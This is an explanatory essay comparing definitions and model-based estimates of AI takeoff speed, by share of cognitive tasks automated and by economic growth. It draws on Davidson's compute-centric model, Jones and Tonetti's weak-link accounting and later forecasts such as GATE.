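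Research on everything else would take longer to affect output. Davidson leaves it out of his model, and expects it to raise output less at first than using AI to produce goods and services would. Doubling all the inputs to production doubles output immediately, whereas doubling the number of researchers only doubles the pace of discoveries, which take years to add up.

Rapid growth in computing power can also keep output growing quickly while the share of automated tasks stays the same. In a version of Davidson's model without the bottlenecks, AI's contribution to growth is

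$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of cognitive tasks automated} \times \text{growth rate of effective compute}$$

If effective compute grows by 100% a year and AI has automated 60% of cognitive tasks, AI adds 30 percentage points to growth. This calculation sets ρ to zero, so the automated tasks' share of spending never shrinks. If ρ is negative, that share shrinks, and the tasks contribute less and less to growth unless AI keeps automating new ones.

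### What past automation shows

Jones and Tonetti try to measure these effects in history. They use government data on American output, workers, capital and incomes, covering all private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and several industries since 1987. They try to explain growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth left after accounting for growth in workers and capital. This growth averaged 1.2% a year in American business.

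No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate it. For each industry, ChatGPT listed 150 tasks that were essential throughout the past century and that people could do in principle. It then classified each task as automated or not for each year from 1920 to 2020. For private business as a whole, they put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

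The 81% figure doesn't conflict with Davidson's 2023 estimate of less than 1% for AI. Jones and Tonetti include every kind of machine and give old tasks equal weight, so they fully count a task that machines took over completely in 1960, which Davidson's measure excludes.

Their accounting splits productivity growth into two parts:

$$\text{productivity growth} = \text{baseline} + \text{capital share of income} \times (\text{machine improvement} - \text{human improvement})$$

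The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with everything else that affects productivity, such as higher-quality products. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 6.2 percentage points a year faster than people did. Capital received about 35% of income, so this gap accounts for roughly 2.2 points of growth a year, more than total productivity growth.

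They also estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. Productivity growth would have been at least 1.5 percentage points a year lower, enough to eliminate it. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the Baumol effect would have made those tasks almost worthless. Capital's share of income would have fallen to at most 0.4%, compared with the actual 42% in 2023. If automation had stopped in individual industries in 1987, at least 95% of later productivity growth in software and 74% in motor vehicles would have disappeared, but only 30% in computers.

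Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output *weak links*. They argue that growth came from replacing weak links one after another with machines that were improving quickly, and that better versions of the existing machines would not have been enough.

Oddly, their estimates also imply that everything apart from better machines made the economy *less* productive for 73 years, because the baseline for private business is −0.9% a year at best. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may have got worse at their tasks, or that the economy put workers and capital to worse use. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly automation spread were too high. If it spread half as fast, the baseline could be as high as 0.7% a year, and stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 45% of productivity growth instead of all of it. Jones and Tonetti call the reliance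 on ChatGPT the weak link in their results and expect the numbers to change, though the direction of the finding seems more secure than its size.

They also use the model to project future growth as machines gradually take over research as well as production. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output per person is only 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. These results hold whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3% of them, because the difference matters only near the end of automation. If AI also makes research 25% more productive, output per person is 22% above trend after 20 years.

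These modest numbers follow largely from the assumption that AI will continue the past pattern of automation. Between 1950 and 2023, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 41 years. The forecast of slow acceleration is therefore good evidence about what AI would do if it spread like earlier machines, but it is little evidence about AI that could do most cognitive work within a decade.

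### Explosive or modest growth?

Economists who take explosive growth seriously usually mean around 30% a year or more. In a National Bureau of Economic Research survey, Trammell and Korinek write that AI has raised the possibility of a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution. Jones and Tonetti cite an earlier version of the survey as one of the works showing how explosive growth could follow if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

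*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, examines the objections to this scenario and ranks slow automation among the more compelling ones. In one set of simulations, the review assumes that full automation raises output a hundredfold. If that process takes more than about 18 years, growth averages less than 30% a year.

But an average can hide a burst of growth at the end. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so that if full automation is possible at all, it is difficult to construct a scenario without explosive growth. Davidson's upper multiplier shows why. Each time AI takes over half of the tasks that people still do, output rises eightfold. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year:

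| Share of tasks automated | Years taken | Rise in output | Average extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 50 | 8 times | 4% |
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 8 times | 9% |
| 75% to 87.5% | 12.5 | 8 times | 18% |
| 87.5% to 93.75% | 6.25 | 8 times | 39% |

Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but growth becomes explosive towards the end. This result assumes unlimited AI work on every automated task and no shortage of capital. With a fixed amount of capital, automating the first half of cognitive tasks would multiply output by up to 2.2, and automating the second half would multiply it by only another 1.8. The argument for explosive growth therefore depends on building factories and equipment quickly enough to keep pace with automation.

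Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less from the next decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In a reply, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would add up to about 1% and 7%. In Davidson's model with a fixed amount of capital, AI would produce those gains by matching people at about 2% and 13% of cognitive tasks. Acemoglu did not make his estimate this way, but the comparison suggests that he and Davidson disagree mainly about how much AI will be able to do, and how soon.

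The weak-link argument is more fundamental, because it applies even if AI becomes extremely capable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarises several versions of it. In a 2017 paper, Aghion and colleagues accepted that AI could in principle lead to runaway growth by replacing human researchers, but concluded that the sectors hardest to improve would still hold growth back. Benjamin Jones argued similarly in 2025 that if AI speeds up most steps of a research project but one remains slow, that step limits the whole project. A drug trial, for example, may have to last for years however quickly AI designs the drug.

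Both sides use much the same model and agree about its extremes. If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the pace at which they improve at those tasks. If machines can do everything, including research and building more machines, growth can explode, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's own simulation of full automation. The two sides disagree about how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks, and whether it will ever take over all of them. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or comforting a patient with dementia at night.

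Their examples are persuasive about how difficult the work is, but less so about how much that difficulty would limit output. The weak-link model assumes that every task on the list is essential, but people might build new houses designed for robots to wire instead of rewiring old ones. The more easily people can avoid scarce tasks this way, the closer ρ is to zero and the weaker the bottleneck. But people may also insist on human teachers and carers even when machines can do the job, and no improvement in AI would remove that limit.

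More recent work arguing for explosive growth accepts that bottlenecks exist and examines whether AI can overcome them. Davidson and colleagues have built a model in which inventions in one field help research in others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports their finding that runaway growth is possible even with bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This seems a better argument for explosive growth than assuming that bottlenecks are weak, but it makes the result depend even more on the speed of automation. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, treats the same uncertainty more cautiously. It uses a task-based model to compare scenarios for growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030, and attaches no probabilities to them.

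Physical work makes it difficult to apply any of these results to AGI as Davidson defines it, which automates only cognitive tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, consider the full automation of the world economy. AGI might design good robots quickly, but physical labour would also be a weak link until the robots could build more of themselves.

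## How long do models say takeoff lasts under each definition?

In Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and growth in world output takes a median of 2.4 years to go from 5% to 20% a year. These figures are the most direct comparison of the two definitions available because they come from the same simulations. The growth figure is less reliable because the model includes no delay between creating an AI system and putting it to work.

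### The loop inside the model

Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power, possibly an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. He can therefore measure every training run in one unit, the number of arithmetic operations it would have taken with 2020 algorithms. For the largest training run in the world,

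$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Multiply the three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Read off the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with this much compute can perform, and check that there are enough chips to replace the people doing them.
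3. Use the production formula for partly automated work to calculate output, chip research and software research.
4. Let the research improve chips and software, and let the extra output raise spending on training.
5. Go back to the first step with the new values.

Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10^32 operations, and training AI that can do all of them takes 10^36.

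People also invest more as AI improves. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate 6% of tasks. The number of people and amount of equipment in chip research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the largest training run uses a rising share of the world's chips until that share reaches a cap.

AI contributes little to the loop at first, so rising human investment drives most of the early acceleration. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's effect on software and chip progress becomes significant compared with that of rising human investment when AI has automated roughly 25% of cognitive tasks. Its effect on training budgets, which works through economic growth, becomes significant only at about 45%. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the last stages of takeoff pass much faster than the first because early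 systems speed up research a little, while later ones do most of the research.

### The distance from 20% to 100%

The length of takeoff depends on how far effective compute has to rise and how fast it rises. Davidson's best guess is that it has to rise by four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Only the amount of compute that AGI requires affects his results more than the size of this rise.

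Some of his evidence suggests a longer distance. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size, a factor of 90,000 or about five orders of magnitude, might take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less computing power than others, and paid work is more varied than benchmarks.

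The distance could be even longer if the hardest tasks require a different kind of training. Suppose AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take ten seconds of thinking each, but can learn the rest only from examples that take a month each. Each of the longer examples requires more than 200,000 times as much thinking, which alone adds about five orders of magnitude to the distance.

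Comparisons with brains suggest a shorter distance. Davidson estimates that a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. By extrapolation, a brain ten times as big would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, so the distance would be two orders of magnitude.

He admits that this extrapolation is heroic, and its starting figure is also shaky. *Takeoff speeds report* discusses one of the studies behind that figure in an appendix. The study found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and IQ overall, but only 0.18 within families. Part of the link may therefore come from upbringing and health, in which case extra brain size adds less intelligence and the gap is wider. AI's abilities are also less even than a person's, so a system could reach 20% long before it could do the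 rest.

It is hard to automate only part of a job, which suggests a shorter distance. Davidson used his judgement to balance these considerations and chose a figure of four, but nobody has measured the distance directly.

### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimates how long takeoff would last if people used AI only for demonstrations. In his example, one of the four orders of magnitude comes from devoting a ten times larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run. The other three come from better software, better chips and more chips, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, those three take 7.5 years, so takeoff would last about eight years.

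The full simulation includes bottlenecks that this sum leaves out, and in it takeoff lasts about 12 years without any help from AI. When AI automates work on software, chips and the production of goods and services, the feedback shortens takeoff to about five years.

These results use a single best guess for every input. Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, with inputs drawn at random between conservative and aggressive values. He redrew most of the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many combinations of a wide gap and an easily trained AGI, because they would have put the 20% mark within reach of existing systems. The median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median takeoff fell to about four years.

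In some of the simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those simulations, AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins, which brings the median takeoff down to 2.9 years. One takeoff in ten lasts less than 0.8 years, and one in ten lasts more than 12.5 years.

The shortest takeoffs mostly combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap by using more of the existing chips in one run. Takeoff is also faster if AGI is easier to train. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, with one in ten lasting less than 0.5 years and one in ten more than 6.1.

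### Task share and growth in the same simulations

*Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on what appears to be a development copy of the model's website, lists both measures of takeoff. Its figures for the task-based measure match those in Davidson's published study.

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Years from 5% to 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.7 |
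| 20th | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 50th (median) | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| 99th | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Mean | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The two medians are six months apart, but the 10th and 90th percentiles of either measure differ by a factor of more than 15. Within this model, uncertainty about the inputs affects the estimated length of takeoff far more than the choice of definition does. The version of the model also matters more than the definition. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives a median of 3.6 years for the task-share definition, which differs from the results page by 0.7 years.

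This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's assumptions almost guarantee that growth follows capability. The model calculates output from the share of tasks that AI has automated, and it includes no delay between an AI system's arrival and its use throughout the economy.

The percentiles also don't show how the two definitions compare within a single simulation. A run with a median takeoff by one definition may have a much longer or shorter one by the other, and two intervals of similar length can begin in different years. Combining separate percentiles can also be misleading. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median year is 2038 for 20% automation and 2043 for 100%, five years later, but the median takeoff lasts under three years. Each median comes from ranking the runs separately, and the takeoff lengths include only the 89% of runs that reach full automation before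 2100.

Other measures from the same simulations give similar lengths. AI takes a median of 2.1 years to raise combined cognitive output from two to ten times what people would produce without it. In AI software and hardware research, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. This is longer than in the general economy because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, when less AI help is available to speed up progress.

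The page also gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff" but doesn't define the term, so it isn't clear whether this refers to Christiano's test.

### Inputs that later data have overtaken

All these results depend on data from 2022 and early 2023. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a forum post apparently from early 2025, replaces some of the inputs with later figures from Epoch AI. The effective compute of leading training runs was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. Algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year, whereas Davidson had cautiously assumed that it doubled every two and a half years.

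Crossing four orders of magnitude takes about ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth. At 12-fold annual growth, it takes less than four years, even without help from AI.

Takeoff itself may not speed up by that much, though. Part of the faster growth comes from companies spending more on training, and they have started doing this before AI can do 20% of tasks. In Davidson's model, much of this increase comes after investors recognise AI's potential, and it is a major reason why his shortest takeoffs are so short. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* predicts that the growth in spending will become hard to sustain around 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training alone. If companies use up the easiest increases before takeoff starts, they will have fewer left during it.

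The post also reduces the compute needed for AGI from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. Its author estimates that AI systems of late 2024, trained with up to about 10^27 operations of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's best-guess inputs imply that AI can't automate anything until about 10^30 operations. If the post's estimate is right, his compute requirements are too high at every level of automation.

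The 2.5% figure is hard to check, and the author considers anything from 1% to 10% possible. The choice within that range makes little difference, since 1% would raise the requirement only to 5 × 10^32. The assumed distance between 1% and 100% matters more. In the post's conservative scenario, it is eight orders of magnitude instead of six, and the requirement rises to 10^35. The post also uses the 2.5%, which refers to AI research, to estimate the requirement for the whole economy. Davidson thinks AI research is probably easier to automate, so this step may make full automation seem closer than it is.

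With faster compute growth and the lower requirement, the model reaches full automation in late 2028 instead of 2040. After considering slower scenarios too, the author estimates around 2030. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. Takeoff in AI research therefore lasts about two years, less than half of Davidson's median.

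However, the author calculated these scenarios in spreadsheets that leave out the model's feedback loops, and added AI's effect on research by hand. They are better treated as rough estimates than as new simulation results. They also focus on task automation, so the 2.4-year figure for growth still depends on the 2023 inputs.

### Deployment delays and investment

Delays in adopting AI affect takeoff length differently under the two definitions. The task-share definition counts work that AI could take over within a year, so slow adoption lengthens takeoff only indirectly, by postponing AI's help with further research. Davidson doesn't expect long adoption delays in AI research or chip production, because these industries face fewer regulations and don't have to win the trust of ordinary customers.

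Under the growth definition, delays in deploying AI can shorten takeoff as well as lengthen it. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035. If firms need five years to adopt the earlier systems but only one to adopt the later ones, the economic effects arrive between 2035 and 2036, so a five-year rise in capability would produce a one-year jump in output. If firms instead adopt the earlier systems within a year, but regulation holds back the later ones for ten, the effects are spread from 2031 to 2045. Davidson's model cannot distinguish these cases.

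The model also has displaced workers move into other jobs immediately. In a forum reply, Davidson accepts that this is wrong when AI takes over a whole occupation, such as trucking, and that slower moves between jobs would slow takeoff. He expects the effect to be larger in the general economy than in AI research, where he thinks AI will take over parts of jobs. Since research drives most of the rise in AI's capabilities, he doubts that modelling these moves better would change his task-share results much. His argument applies less to growth, which depends on the rest of the economy.

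He is more critical of his treatment of investment, which he calls "a significant weakness" of the report. He assumes growth rates for spending before and after the wake-up point and doesn't model whether firms would find the spending profitable. The assumed rates affect how long takeoff lasts under both definitions, because investment determines how quickly effective compute rises.

Davidson adjusted his results by eye for some of these limitations. His median stayed at three years, but the range widened, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. He expected practical delays to make takeoff generally about 30% longer. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He gave about a 6% chance that, somewhere around human level, AI would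 suddenly improve by more than the previous ten years of progress.

### Could AI get stuck partway?

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* argues that AI may need further breakthroughs, which would delay it beyond Davidson's dates. It says there was no empirical evidence that language models could abstract, generalise or use common sense. It also lists weaknesses in formal logic, mathematics, causal reasoning and generalising beyond the training data, and attributes them partly to deep learning's reliance on correlations.

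This evidence is about the models of 2022 and 2023, and later tests have weakened it. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cites a 2024 research engineering benchmark from the testing organisation METR, in which leading models scored about as well as human researchers who had roughly four hours for the tasks. When both had more time, people improved much more than the models. The result is evidence against the idea that AI is generally unable to reason, but it doesn't show whether AI can handle projects that last for months.

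If the review is right that breakthroughs are missing, full automation will arrive later, but takeoff need not last longer. The effect on its length depends on where AI stalls. If AI stalls before it can do 20% of tasks, both the start and the end of takeoff are delayed. A stall after 20% makes takeoff longer, though much of the progress could still come in a sudden final step if the missing breakthrough unlocks most of the remaining tasks at once.

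Davidson argues that takeoff is unlikely to last decades unless AGI is extremely hard to train. AI that could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to output would attract huge investment and speed up research. Unless AGI's requirements were extreme, effective compute would then reach them within about ten years. But this argument considers only compute. If the first 20% of tasks are those with abundant training data, and good data for the rest are scarce, AI could stall after automating 20%. Investors could then lose interest, and takeoff could be long even if AGI required a fairly modest amount of compute. Davidson lists the omission of data as a limitation of his model, since data could make takeoff either slower or faster than the model predicts.

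A critic who examined the model's code found a related problem in the curve that converts effective compute into a share of tasks. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the estimate for 20% of tasks. The natural way to enter this in the model is to raise the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and widen the gap between the two requirements from four orders of magnitude to seven. But the code then also cuts the compute needed for the easiest 5% of tasks about 12-fold, and investors start scaling up AI spending about two and a half years sooner.

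The critic rewrote the curve so that the early tasks kept their original requirements, and takeoff in this example lengthened from 8.6 years to 11. The original curve has some merit, because if the hard tasks turn out to be more spread out in difficulty, the easy ones may be too. But the example shows that the result depends on an assumption not shown among the model's main inputs.

### Later models measure different intervals

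*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Project's newer model, which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The time between these milestones isn't directly comparable to Davidson's 2.9 years. AI could fully automate coding before or after it automates 20% of all tasks. Superintelligence comes after AI first matches professionals at everything, so the period includes progress that Davidson counts as happening after takeoff.

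The new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, the project's earlier scenario. A major reason is that, in the new model, AI speeds up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Davidson's results also depend on the size of this early speedup, because partial automation reduces his best-guess takeoff from 12 years to five. If partial automation speeds up research less than he assumed, takeoff will be longer by the task-share definition. The acceleration might also come later and be more abrupt, as in the central scenario of *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, where algorithms and chips start to improve dramatically only once AI automates more than 80% of AI research.

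GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, is closer to the growth definition because it simulates how AI investment and automation affect output. It also addresses the weakness Davidson identified in his treatment of investment by calculating how much spending would be worthwhile, rather than assuming how fast spending rises.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that after full automation. Epoch AI says the figure raises several puzzles, but its work on the model has also led it to think that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of scenarios.

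Actual investors are far from this optimum, partly because of physical obstacles. *Takeoff speeds report* points out that in 2022 a buyer with $100 billion to spend on AI chips could not have found enough to buy. If real investment falls short of GATE's optimum, growth will probably accelerate later than it does in the model. Davidson's assumed spending could instead be too low if investors respond strongly to the prospect of automating most paid work.

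Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* compares its most extreme scenario with Davidson's model and with work by Erdil and colleagues that appears to be GATE. In that scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Spread evenly over four years, this gain would add about seven percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then pass the 5% starting point but remain well below 20%.

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compilation of economic forecasts, reports that in the baseline scenario of Korinek and Suh's model, AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18% a year. At that rate, output doubles every 4.2 years. AI would have completed its takeoff by the task-share definition, but growth would fall just short of Davidson's 20% threshold and the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

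## Do the two definitions begin and end at the same points?

The two definitions differ on where takeoff ends as well as where it begins. AI that could do all cognitive work would probably bring growth above 20% a year at some stage, but the two events could come years or even decades apart. Either could come first, depending mainly on how quickly people put AI to use and how quickly they can build machines for it to work with. The starting points can also come in either order.

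A task share is a level, and growth is a rate of change. Growth depends on how fast AI is taking over tasks, so no particular share of tasks corresponds to 5% or 20% growth.

Davidson writes in his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. That is far beyond the 20% starting point, but it took three centuries, and world output never grew by anything like 20% a year. He thinks that if AI took over 20% of today's tasks over many decades, that might also feel like ordinary progress.

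### The thresholds side by side

| Definition | Starting point | Endpoint | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, task share | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Capability |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, number of AGIs | None | Enough computing power for 10 billion AGIs | Capability |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, value added | People and AI produce twice the cognitive output of people alone | Ten times | Capability |
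| *Takeoff speeds report*, economic impact | AI adds $5 trillion a year | Growth rises about tenfold, to 30% | Impact |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, growth | 5% a year | 20% a year | Impact |
| Davidson, growth in the summary | 5% a year | 30% a year | Impact |
| Christiano's test | Output doubles in four years (19% a year) | Output doubles in one year (100% a year) | Impact |
| Cotra's transformative AI | None | AI could raise growth tenfold | Potential impact |

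Even the growth definitions end at different points. If growth started at 5% and rose by five percentage points every year, it would reach 20% after three years, 30% after five and 100% after 19.

The starting points based on impact can also differ. An extra $5 trillion a year is about 5% of world output. If AI took three years to add that much, annual growth would rise from 3% to about 4.7%. AI would then have a significant impact by one of Davidson's measures without starting a takeoff by the other.

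### When growth passes 5%

By Davidson's estimate, output rises by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.95 if AI takes over 20% of tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, the range falls to between 1.11 and 1.36. The effect on annual growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. The last two columns of this table include ordinary growth of 3% a year:

| Years to take over 20% of tasks | Extra growth per year | Total growth per year | Total growth with fixed capital |
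|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8–25% | 11–29% | 7–14% |
| 10 | 2–7% | 5–10% | 4–6% |
| 20 | 1–3% | 4–7% | 4–5% |

At a three-year pace, economic growth passes 5% before AI has automated the first 20% of tasks. At a ten-year pace, growth ends up close to 5%, and at a twenty-year pace it might never reach 5%.

Fairly small changes in pace change the result. Suppose AI only matches the people it replaces, so that output rises by the lower multiplier. If AI takes over two percentage points of all tasks every year, growth passes 5% immediately. At 1.5 points a year, growth passes 5% when AI does about 22% of tasks, which is almost exactly where takeoff starts under the task-share definition. At one point a year, growth doesn't pass 5% until AI does nearly half of all tasks.

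Davidson's simulations put the growth starting point first. This table converts his median doubling times for world output before full automation into growth rates:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time (years) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

AI reaches 20% of cognitive tasks about three years before full automation, based on the median length of takeoff, or about five years before, based on the gap between the median dates. Economic growth at that point is between 9% and a little over 20%, so by the growth definition, takeoff would already be well under way and might even be over. These comparisons are rough because they combine separate medians.

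If we interpolate between the rows, growth passes 5% about eight years before full automation and three to five years before AI reaches 20% of tasks. The model leaves out deployment delays, and a real delay of more than three to five years would put 5% growth after the 20% mark. A delay that long is plausible, since Davidson points out that new technologies such as computers and the internet typically take decades to noticeably affect growth.

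### Why full automation should bring explosive growth

The argument for a shared endpoint is that factories could make AI workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an economy in which human-level AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour. Doubling the industries that produce AI and robots would then more than double output, because twice as many factories would make twice as many products and the larger population of AIs would probably also find more efficient ways to run the factories.

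Building more machines has not had this effect in the past. According to the same paper, the capital stock has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but only around a quarter of all income goes to capital, so capital accumulation does not explain most of the growth in incomes.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that divides production into hardware and software. In this model, growth can accelerate tenfold only if machines can take over all of production. The long-run growth rate then follows the growth of computing power and robots.

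This is weaker evidence for a shared endpoint than it seems, because the paper leaves human physical labour out of its future scenarios. Once AI can do all the cognitive work in such a model, no human work remains to limit production, whereas at Davidson's endpoint people may still do the physical work.

The two endpoints also don't coincide in Davidson's simulations. Growth passes 20% about three years before full automation, and even Christiano's one-year doubling comes between one and two years before full automation. If deployment were delayed by more than about three years, growth would pass 20% after full automation instead.

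### What the shared endpoint requires

The first requirement is robots, or some other way to expand physical work quickly. Davidson estimates that unlimited AGIs would raise output four- to sixfold with existing capital and technology. If that gain were spread over five years, it would add about 32 to 43 percentage points to annual growth, easily enough to reach his endpoint. Over twenty years, it would add only about 7 to 9 points, bringing total growth to about 10% to 13%.

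With ordinary growth of 3% a year, a fourfold gain has to arrive within about nine years for growth to average 20% a year, and a sixfold gain within about twelve. If Jones and Tonetti are right that infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by only 50%, that gain would have to arrive in less than three years. Growth could still pass 20% in a single year, but keeping it above 20% would take more machines, better technology or both.

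Physical work might remain unautomated for much longer than that. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a simple hypothetical economy in which automating physical work takes far more computing power than automating cognitive work. AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. For most of the 80 years in between, labour still receives about half of all income, because people are still needed for the physical half of production. The example illustrates a possible gap and isn't a forecast. The gap's length depends on the computing power assumed for physical work, which AGI might reduce by designing better robots.

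*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise predicts that physical capital, such as compute and robots, will replace human thinking as the main limit on growth. It adds that AI's share of output might rise sharply for a time before the shortage of capital starts to limit growth. The more equipment built for people that AI could operate, the larger this surge would be. If AI could drive existing forklifts and run existing factories, growth might pass 20% for a year or two and then fall back. A definition that ends at the first year of 20% growth would count this brief spike as a completed takeoff.

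Capital may also be insufficient without data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines can take over more tasks as data accumulates. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but if both do, each helps the other accumulate and output becomes infinite in a finite time. The infinite output shouldn't be taken literally, but the model treats the share of tasks automated as partly a result of economic growth. A slow economy could therefore delay the task-share endpoint as well as the growth endpoint.

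People would also have to put the AI to use, which the task-share endpoint doesn't require.

Finally, national accounts would have to keep capturing what the economy produces, which is easiest while it serves human buyers. Wages need not stay high for this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, in which wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, but output keeps growing by 18% a year. Capital owners can still buy goods, and spending on new machines also counts towards output. But recorded output would miss much of the economy if AIs produced mainly for themselves.

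Even with human buyers, GDP could be a poor guide to physical expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes growth in factories, buildings and manufactured goods from growth in GDP. The number of factories could double every year while measured GDP rose much more slowly, because the Baumol effect would hold GDP back. The many new kinds of product would also make GDP ambiguous.

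Korinek and Suh's scenario also shows why the exact threshold should not be relied on too heavily. Growth of 18% a year never reaches Davidson's endpoint, but over twenty years it multiplies output about 27 times, and it would be strange to deny that this had transformed the economy.

### Four ways takeoff could go

To compare the definitions, suppose AI's capabilities follow the same path in several different worlds. In this invented path, AI takes three years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, close to Davidson's median:

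| Years after AI reaches 20% | Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | Growth over the previous year, if firms use AI at once |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 4.6% |
| −3 | 4% | 6% |
| −2 | 7% | 8% |
| −1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0 | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 100% | 62% |

The growth figures use the model with fixed capital, in which full cognitive automation raises output fourfold. They assume unlimited AI work on every automated task and add 3% a year for ordinary growth. Both assumptions are crude, but they allow a comparison in which only people's use of the AI changes.

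| Scenario | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Time from 5% to 20% growth | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth deployment | 3 years | About 4 years | Slow, if output ever doubles in one year |
| Regulation delays use | 3 years | Growth never reaches 20% | No verdict |
| AI works mainly inside AI laboratories | 3 years or less | Less than a year | Fast |
| Sudden loss of human control | Up to 3 years | Growth may never reach 5% | Depends on what counts as output |

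Suppose deployment is smooth, with firms taking a year to adopt each new generation of AI. Growth first passes 5% two years before AI reaches 20% of tasks, and 20% two years after. The two definitions give takeoffs of similar length, but over different periods. Under the growth definition, takeoff also ends a year before AI can do every task, while growth is still rising.

This path gets a different label under Christiano's test. Output more than doubles in four years but grows by at most 62% in any single year. If new factories and robots later make output double in one year, the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI went from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in three years.

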